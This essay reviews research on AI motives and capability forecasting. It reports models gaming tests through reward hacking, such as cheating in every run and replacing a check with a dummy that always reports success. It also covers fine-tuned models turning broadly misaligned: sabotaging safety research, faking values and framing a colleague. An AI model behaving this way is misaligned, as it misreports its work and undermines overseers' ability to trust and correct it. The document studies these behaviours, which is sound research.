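Critics of the word "rogue" also worry about blame. Ahmed thinks the word is convenient for AI companies because the people who built the agents seem less responsible if the public believes the agents act autonomously. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can all say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

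Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether humanising language about AI changes people's views. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read either humanising or plain versions of articles about AI. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to how much responsibility they assigned to developers. However, the articles were neutral explanations, not reports of an agent going rogue. A separate group read frightening articles about AI, which changed their views of its effect on society but not their ranking of developers. Either opinions about blame are hard to change in one sitting, or the ranking was too coarse to detect a change. Hou and colleagues also leave open whether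 years of exposure to such language would have an effect.

Developers can be responsible for systems that have motives. A dog has motives, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. Wells Fargo paid for its employees' fraud even though thousands of them had chosen to commit it. The deflationary language can also misplace blame. If the booking agent only did what it was told, the fault would seem to lie with the man who wanted a Pilates class, even though he had no part in training it. Attributing its rule-breaking to a disposition that training produced, or failed to remove, directs attention to the developer.

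Like Yudkowsky and Soares, those who say that people have motives and AI systems have none are claiming a difference in kind, but they usually want to reduce alarm. Bode argues that the agents are nothing like the murderous computer HAL 9000 because they are clumsy and have no agenda. Computational Complexity expresses more concern about human misuse and misplaced trust than about hostile AI. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) describes a conflict between the view that we are unleashing dangerous forces and the view that we are just making software do many new things.

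AI systems could lack motives and still be dangerous. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a user tricked into sending real money would hardly be consoled to know that the chatbot was only playing a part. Sornette and his co-authors expect AI to amplify coercion by removing the delays and institutional frictions that have limited it among people. Moody rejects the word "rogue", but the same article reports that researchers are increasingly concerned and are calling for a slowdown.

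## How unexpected motives arise in trained models

Whether AI motives start near ours or far from them depends on what training does. Since 2025, researchers have been able to study this fairly directly by training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour and looking for changes in everything else it does.

### Insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI chatbot, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the answer did not mention it. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about a fifth of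 its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley's team had not trained the model to do any of this and found the effect by accident.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set produced broad misalignment. The second result is more informative because those models learned to write exactly the same code, but the new requests changed what that code implied about its author. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, whereas a teacher's request gives an innocent reason to include one. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model trained on the original requests became malicious because malice best explained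 the answers it was learning to give.

Later work found some misalignment in this control too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same legitimate requests, then asked the eight questions in similar wording, saying that the answer was for a class and "for legitimate purposes only". On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when the questions lacked that wording. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model. In GPT-4.1, however, giving a good reason for the bad code had not entirely prevented misalignment, which appeared mainly when the questions resembled the training requests.

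### A bad character inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside such models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the activity in one layer of a model into many separate features, which researchers interpret by looking for the texts that activate each one most. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, the team picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then artificially strengthened each one to see what the model would do, and found ten that strongly influenced misalignment.

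The most powerful of these ten features was most active on remarks by morally dubious characters in the pre-training text, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, while suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm and satire, including satirical bad advice.

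Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad answers reinforces anything that makes such answers more likely, including one of the wicked characters that the network learned in pre-training. In their account, the character's other habits then show up in conversations about money or politics.

Their other experiments fit this account. Wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as insecure code, and a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning worked too, although the model then received only a score for each answer and had no villainous text to copy. Wang's team takes this as a sign that a bad character was already present in the network and easy to reach. Some of their models even mentioned one, such as a "bad boy persona", in the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a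 model writes before it answers. (How far anyone can trust such text is a separate problem.)

The change was also easy to reverse. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave bad answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. However, some kinds of misbehaviour did not return fully to their original level on a broader set of tests, and Dubiński's team found a remnant even after 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Their model seemed fine until they asked it to format its answers as Python code. It then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that cue.

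If this account is right, Hanson and Carlsmith have a point, because the content of the motive that surprised the developers came from people and is easy to recognise. But it came through text, where villains tend to be bad in every respect, and a network learns which kinds of behaviour occur together there. Real wrongdoers are mostly more ordinary. The Wells Fargo clerks who forged signatures did not, as far as anyone knows, become Nazis as a result. A manager who expected a misbehaving model to be like a misbehaving clerk would therefore underestimate how far the misbehaviour could spread.

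### Predicting where it spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this spread is predictable. A network represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure the distance between two prompts' representations. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the prompts in the harmful training set. Then they trained the models and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for evil. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with a less evil answer.

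This figure is impressive, but it makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and compared the averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The scores are also rough, since the model's judgements correlated with a human's at only about 0.6.

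The method fails when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Paraphrasing a question or adding a few random tokens to the end could greatly change how evil the answer was, and distance hardly predicted these changes (the correlations ran from −0.23 to +0.07). Li's team did better with a direction fitted to the misaligned model's answers, which gave correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But fitting this direction requires training the misaligned model first, so it is less useful as a forecast. The team tested only fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning.

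Li and colleagues think their results are evidence against the idea of an evil persona. A model that has only been instructed to be evil shows no consistent relation between distance and evil, with an average correlation of −0.08. The internal direction associated with misalignment also depends on the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar, but the direction from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from about 4% to 15%. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

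This is good evidence against a single evil character that takes over the whole model, but weaker evidence against characters in general. Wang's team had also found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that appear only in certain contexts. A character that appears mainly in situations like those it was trained in would produce much the same pattern of distances as Li's team observed.

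Someone with access to the network could therefore have predicted fairly well where the misalignment would appear, but hardly anyone knew to look for it before Betley's accidental discovery. Wang's team found a different kind of early warning in the toxic persona feature, which became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Their behavioural tests detected nothing until the share was between 25% and 75%.

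### Cheating that nobody meant to teach

All of these datasets were deliberately harmful. Developers seldom train a model on answers they know to be harmful, but they often reward cheating by mistake. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of rewarding cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to have values it lacked, although training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours.

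The most effective remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but cheating now had a different meaning, as with the insecure code, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

Sociologists have long argued that a boy whom everyone calls a thief may come to think of himself as one and steal. Similarly, a model might learn that it is the sort of agent that breaks rules if it cheats when cheating is forbidden, but not if it cheats with permission.

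Later experiments support part of this comparison. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave the open model Llama 3.3 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat and became more misaligned on a range of other evaluations. In some runs, they added a sentence to the prompt, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models in those runs cheated just as much but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat.

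Jose and Stastny then tried to change the label in a more lasting way, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a respectable way of finding flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this opinion in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. After learning to cheat, models with this favourable opinion had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had read no such documents. Learning to cheat should have done them little harm if a model's opinion of cheating were what mattered.

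Documents could create a new association, though. When Jose and Stastny invented texts that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, models that later learned to cheat reasoned more in that way. They think pre-training had already linked cheating with wickedness, and some 200 million tokens of invented text were too few to break the link. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a developer could use far more text. Still, a person who sincerely believes a practice is harmless is not usually corrupted by it. In this model, either the belief was shallow or it had little to do with how the habit spread.

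Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute got four open models to cheat quite reliably, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. When the models learned about the cheats from their instructions, even the worst cases averaged only 4% to 6% across the misalignment tests. Averages were higher when the models learned about the cheats from invented documents, reaching 12.8% in one model, mostly because of a single test in which that model framed a colleague for misconduct 65% of the time. Giving the models permission to cheat had no measurable benefit, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a comment exchange that the data were too noisy to conclude much about it.

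Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no wider misalignment. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a more varied set of programming tasks and left them to discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and in one environment it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. But training did not change either model's results on Anthropic's misalignment tests.

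Yudelson and Ivanov also tested the label idea directly. Midway through training, they began telling the model that reward hacking would be "terrible and evil", while continuing to reward it. The model briefly obeyed, then went back to cheating. If disobedience taught a model that it was wicked, this model should have become broadly misaligned, but the misalignment tests still found nothing. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning them on bad examples had produced it. The researchers' best guess is that the reinforcement learning had taught a set of tricks and not a general disposition. They suspect that the documents in Anthropic's study may have primed the model to see reward hacking as one trait of a certain kind of character, though they admit that their own training may have been too weak.

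The label comparison holds in some models and under some kinds of training. A label also affects a boy partly through other people, who stop trusting him or won't give him a job. Nothing like that happens to a model during training, so the label can only affect it through associations it already has or acquires in the process.

### Traits that pass through numbers

The cases so far could be distorted versions of things that happen to people, but it is much harder to find a human counterpart for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a "student", a copy of the original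 model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training. Cloud's team reported that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

A network can acquire another network's liking for owls by training only on numbers the other produced, whereas a child doesn't come to love owls by copying out a parent's numbers. This can happen in a network because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a teacher and a student are copies of a tiny model with two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0. The model's answer to a number puzzle is *u* + *v*, and its liking for owls is *v*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *v* to 1, which also changes its answer to the puzzle from 0 to 1. The student is then trained only to give the answer 1. Training adjusts both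 of its weights equally, because each contributes equally to the error, and stops when both are 0.5. The student then has half of the teacher's liking for owls.

Suppose the student is organised differently, so that its answer to the puzzle is *u* − *v*. To reach 1, training raises *u* to 0.5 and lowers *v* to −0.5, and the student ends up disliking owls. This is roughly why the starting point matters. Cloud and colleagues argued more generally that a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher did and learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject will tend to move in the teacher's direction.

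A shared starting point greatly helps a student model pick up its teacher's biases, but it isn't strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary, because only then do teacher and student have the same internal links between biases and outputs. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small models and found some transfer even between models with different starting weights, training data and architecture. In one model family, when teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group. Among those students, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% beat the controls, with a median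 rise of less than one point.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In Nief's experiments, one model named the wolf about 9% of the time before training. Training on the numbers raised this to as much as 50% with the model's default line of instructions, and to 98% with a line telling it that it was ChatGPT. Most of the gain vanished when the researchers left the line out of the test. They also found no transfer when training adjusted all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of the add-on. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training adjusted all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

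How often the teacher model uses each number partly explains the effect. In the same family of models, random numbers that matched only these frequencies produced between 40% and 92% of the effect. So a teacher with a preference for bears evidently uses certain numbers more often, and the student can pick up the preference from these frequencies alone. In another family, the frequencies produced between 5% and 36% of the effect.

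A fondness for wolves is a minimal motive, and perhaps not a motive at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier tests couldn't show whether the student had acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept it favoured. A student that had acquired only the concept might name wolves without preferring them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits related to the teacher's can also increase in the student, so a teacher's favourite colour may lead the student to favour similar colours too.

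Even so, this is the clearest case of a motive arising in a way that human experience would not lead anyone to expect. A school that worries about a teacher's influence can read the teacher's handouts, but a developer who read every line of the numbers would find nothing about owls to remove. People don't learn by having their brains adjusted to match the output of a near-copy. The difference is still not radical in Adler's sense, because ordinary arithmetic on shared weights accounts for it.

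### How consistent people are

People can easily overestimate how well human motives carry over from one setting to another. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The children marked their own tests after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers, played games in which they could peek, and handled coins that they could pocket. Honesty in one setting was a poor guide to honesty in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, so a child's behaviour on one accounted for only about 5% of the variation on the other. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn honest and dishonest habits for particular situations rather than having a general trait of honesty.

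In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel reviewed research on many other traits and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom exceeded about 0.3. Later psychologists replied that a single test is a noisy measure. If any two tests correlate at 0.23, and all are equally good, the average of ten tests should correlate with the average of another ten at 10 × 0.23 / (1 + 9 × 0.23), or about 0.75. So some children are more honest than others, but it takes many observations to tell.

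A model with emergent misalignment looks surprisingly consistent next to the children Hartshorne and May studied. A child who changed answers on a spelling test often didn't steal the coins, whereas Betley's model was trained to write insecure code and ended up praising Nazis. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, because Hartshorne and May compared children who already differed and did not train any of them to cheat. But they suggest that people shouldn't expect a narrow vice to corrupt someone broadly, and so wouldn't naturally expect this of a machine.

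Other models' behaviour depends on the situation as much as the children's did, but the situations are stranger. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

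Teachers can often guess from their own experience of temptation when a child will be tempted to cheat, but that experience gives no reason to think questions about fishing trips are dangerous. The result still fits Li's finding about distance, since a question about fishing is presumably closer to the poisoned recipes than a question about driving is.

### Whether a concept of goodness drives the system

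Emergent misalignment shows bad habits spreading together in a model. Good habits may do the same, and Wang's team repaired a model's general conduct with a few examples of secure code. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this idea as modest good news about fairly weak systems, and say such systems may turn out to be more useful than they had expected. They don't think it will help much with superintelligence.

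One of their reasons is that the network's direction for "goodness" probably doesn't match actual goodness. It may, for instance, give too much weight to what society approves of and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention an older model, Llama 2, which refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. The danger they see is again extremal Goodhart, so Carlsmith's doubts about that argument apply here too.

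Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason, which has more to do with how motives arise, is that a system can have a concept without being driven by it. They describe present models as switching easily between personas, professing virtue after one light adjustment and vice after another. They are concerned with the machinery that chooses the persona, and they say that nobody knows how to make it robustly pursue one particular concept.

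Jose and Stastny's experiment gives this some support, because their model endorsed one view of cheating, sincerely or not, and then developed as if it held another. The model that misbehaved only when the conversation turned to the sea also supports it. But suppressing the toxic persona feature made misaligned models behave better, so a representation of character was causing at least part of the misbehaviour in those models. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since their prediction is about what happens once a system is too capable to keep playing whatever role its developers give it.

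## Whether scale makes AI systems harder to anticipate

Carlsmith's plan to test a system thoroughly before giving it more freedom works only if developers know roughly what the next, larger system will be able to do and how it will behave when it fails.

They can predict one thing fairly well. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula, which in simpler letters is

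loss = *E* + *A*/*p*ᵃ + *B*/*d*ᵇ

Here *p* is the number of weights, *d* is the amount of training text, and researchers estimate the other numbers from smaller models. If *a* is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of weights shrinks the middle term by about a fifth. But people use models for tasks, and a model's score on a task may not track its loss.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper gives dozens of examples. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models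 with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

One of the examples also involves a failed forecast. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without such a change in design or objective.

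Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger models came mostly from the scoring method. If an answer has 50 steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole answers right |
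|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% |

A tester who gives credit for each step sees a model improve slowly from 45 correct steps to almost 50, while one who accepts only perfect answers sees its success rate jump from near zero. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test.

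When Schaeffer and his co-authors scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in performance turned into smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

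This removes much of the mystery. In Adler's terms, a model that can do the task and one that can't differ in kind only superficially, because a difference of degree in step accuracy explains the gap. But the change can still surprise people in practice, because they often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network may still have no access.

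Forecasting the jump also requires a very accurate estimate of *p* for a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster who expects 0.98 when the truth is 0.99 will predict 36% instead of 61%. On a 200-step task, the prediction will be about 2% instead of 13%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task a model can finish half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 69 steps when *p*, the accuracy on each step, is 0.99, and about 693 when it is 0.999. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

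They also found that *p* does not stay constant. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best in this test fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. Judging by early performance therefore tends to underestimate people, but it would have overestimated these models. Models that had learned to reason at length before answering did not make more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. They could also complete more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four, while its reasoning version managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Someone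 extrapolating from the older models would not have anticipated these improvements.

### Whether the jumps are predictable

Scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress, but they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a chain of correct steps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on MMLU began to rise only once loss fell below a certain point, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

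Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that whether a model acquires a capability depends partly on chance. They trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and the order of its data, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned the method and models that had not. The clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a developer who trains only one model at each size sees a jump when a run first lands in the successful cluster.

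Training a large model is so expensive that its developer usually does it only once, and so sees only one of the outcomes that chance could have produced. Chance affects people too, since even identical twins who grow up together turn out somewhat different. It seems to matter less in larger networks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten versions of each of five small models. Some of the smallest never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten versions of each of the two largest did, usually earlier in training.

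Baherwani's team traced these jumps to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects a network's prediction of the next one. When they copied the attention patterns from just after a jump into the network from just before it, most of the ability appeared at once. So the network already had most of what the ability required before any behavioural test would have revealed this.

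A developer who knew which pattern to look for might get some warning of a new capability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds and watched for induction, the ability to predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. Before a network learns this, some of its attention settles on the immediately preceding token. Howe predicted that induction would emerge 975 training steps after that pattern appeared, give or take 150. In blind trials, the prediction held for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. Loss gave only about 50 steps of warning.

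However, when Howe designed a language in which the pattern was useful for other reasons, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Requiring a second sign removed the false alarms. The study is a single-author preprint on very small models. Its method works only if someone has already named the ability and researchers understand its precursor, so it can't warn of an ability nobody has thought of.

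Predictions from scale alone have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Changing details of the set-up, such as the number of answer choices, could make a smooth curve irregular. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports better results for loss, which could be extrapolated from models with only a few million weights after trying about 256 training configurations at each size. It also relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have much the same abilities, but adds that those abilities may be hard to predict.

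### Forecasts and results

The recent record of forecasts shows the same difference between general progress and particular abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%, which gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from. In the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles).

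Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, combines many tests into a single index, which has risen much more steadily. The best score was 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch had put the earlier trend, from April 2024 to the end of 2025, at about 15 points a year, so extending that trend would have predicted the later score well. The index had not always been so steady. Epoch also found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

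An index can rise steadily while its components jump, because the jumps come at different times. If an index covers 100 tasks and five of them go from impossible to easy each month, it rises by five points a month. An insurer knows roughly how many customers will crash their cars next year but not which ones. Similarly, developers have a fair idea of how much a model's general ability will improve but much less idea of which specific abilities it will gain.

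Recent forecasting errors have often been underestimates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Models also did better on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks in 2026 than the trend since 2024 had implied.

Earlier forecasts underestimated progress partly because developers changed their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale and reports that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a different forecasting method, in which AI judges compare transcripts of models at work to predict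 how able newer models will be. That method also failed in early 2025, when judges that predated the reasoning models underestimated them. A trend drawn from earlier models could not have included the effect of a method that developers had not yet used.

The evidence behind such comparisons is also weaker than it looks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones and became an audit of the data. It found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, that testing procedures changed, and that many observations came from a few sources. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but it scored 99.9% the same day on a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The difference between the 99.9% and the March score therefore reflects a change of software as well as a change of model.

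### A wrong goal or scattered errors

Even someone who could perfectly forecast a model's abilities would not know what it does when it goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable system to pursue the wrong thing consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures instead become less consistent as models take on harder work.

Hägele's team used an old result in statistics that splits error into squared bias plus variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers the same question many times. If it always answers 7, its average is off by 3, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average is right, but the variance is 9. If it alternates between 6 and 10, the squared bias and the variance are both 4. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence",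 which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these cases. This share should be low for a model that steadily pursued a wrong goal and high for one that made random errors.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from scatter, or inconsistency between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more scattered, though about equally accurate.

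The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered. On the hardest questions, the scattered share of error stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

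Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes well beyond their measurements, because the share of error due to variance doesn't show how large the bias or the variance is. If a small model has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has 1 and 3, the share rises from 50% to 75% although both quantities fall. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, makes a similar point about a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, and argues that this is no reassurance that the model has no goals contrary to ours. It adds that the paper in effect assumes that models don't deceive on purpose.

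The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele's team needed questions with a known right answer, and they believe the scoring in their tasks expressed what people wanted. Where scoring does not, they expect bias from the faulty goal to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking is such a case, and the error can be very consistent. In one of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in every run.

An agent with a steady aim can also produce scattered results. A burglar who tries the door on Monday and a window on Tuesday may fail one night and succeed the other, but he wants the same thing both nights. A measure based on results would count some of this variation as scatter. To find out whether an agent has a lasting motive in the functional sense, researchers would need to compare what its different actions tend towards, which is harder than marking answers.

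The idea for the experiments came from an informal survey by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Acquaintances in neuroscience and machine learning listed people, other organisms, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained each one's behaviour. Among organisms, organisations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Models were ranked as much less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

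The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so it is unclear what they were ranking. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that a clever creature may look incoherent only because people understand fewer of its reasons. He also admits that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. If effectiveness is ability multiplied by coherence, an agent with ability 100 and coherence 0.2 scores 20, while one with ability 10 and coherence 0.5 scores 5. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to him, argues for this reason that people should ask how much a system influences its surroundings, not how coherent it is.

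Sohl-Dickstein points out that an incoherent system shows its faults at every stage of development, so people know it is unreliable even if they can't predict its next mistake. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal may do what people want until the difference between its goal and theirs matters. Employers face both problems with their staff, and they can usually plan more easily for a clerk who makes careless mistakes than for one who waits for a chance to embezzle.

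### The range of human ability

Employers also know roughly how much a clerk's abilities can surprise them. In 1913 the mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter of astonishing theorems from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. Hardy had not expected the letter, but he knew that mathematical prodigies existed and roughly what the best of them could do. Billions of people have lived, and their abilities vary within limits that change little from one generation to the next. Nobody can memorise a library in an afternoon, for example, and a bank can design its controls around such limits without knowing whom it will hire.

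Developers have no comparable range for AI systems. They should expect a new model to be roughly as capable as the best existing one, at least, but they have only a few years of models to learn from. Within six months, AI models have gone from solving almost none of a set of puzzles to solving most of them, a jump that has never occurred between one group of school leavers and the next. Epoch's index is a partial substitute for a range. Its recent trend would put the best model at a little over 180 in September 2027, but developers can't tell from that score which tasks such a model could do that today's cannot.

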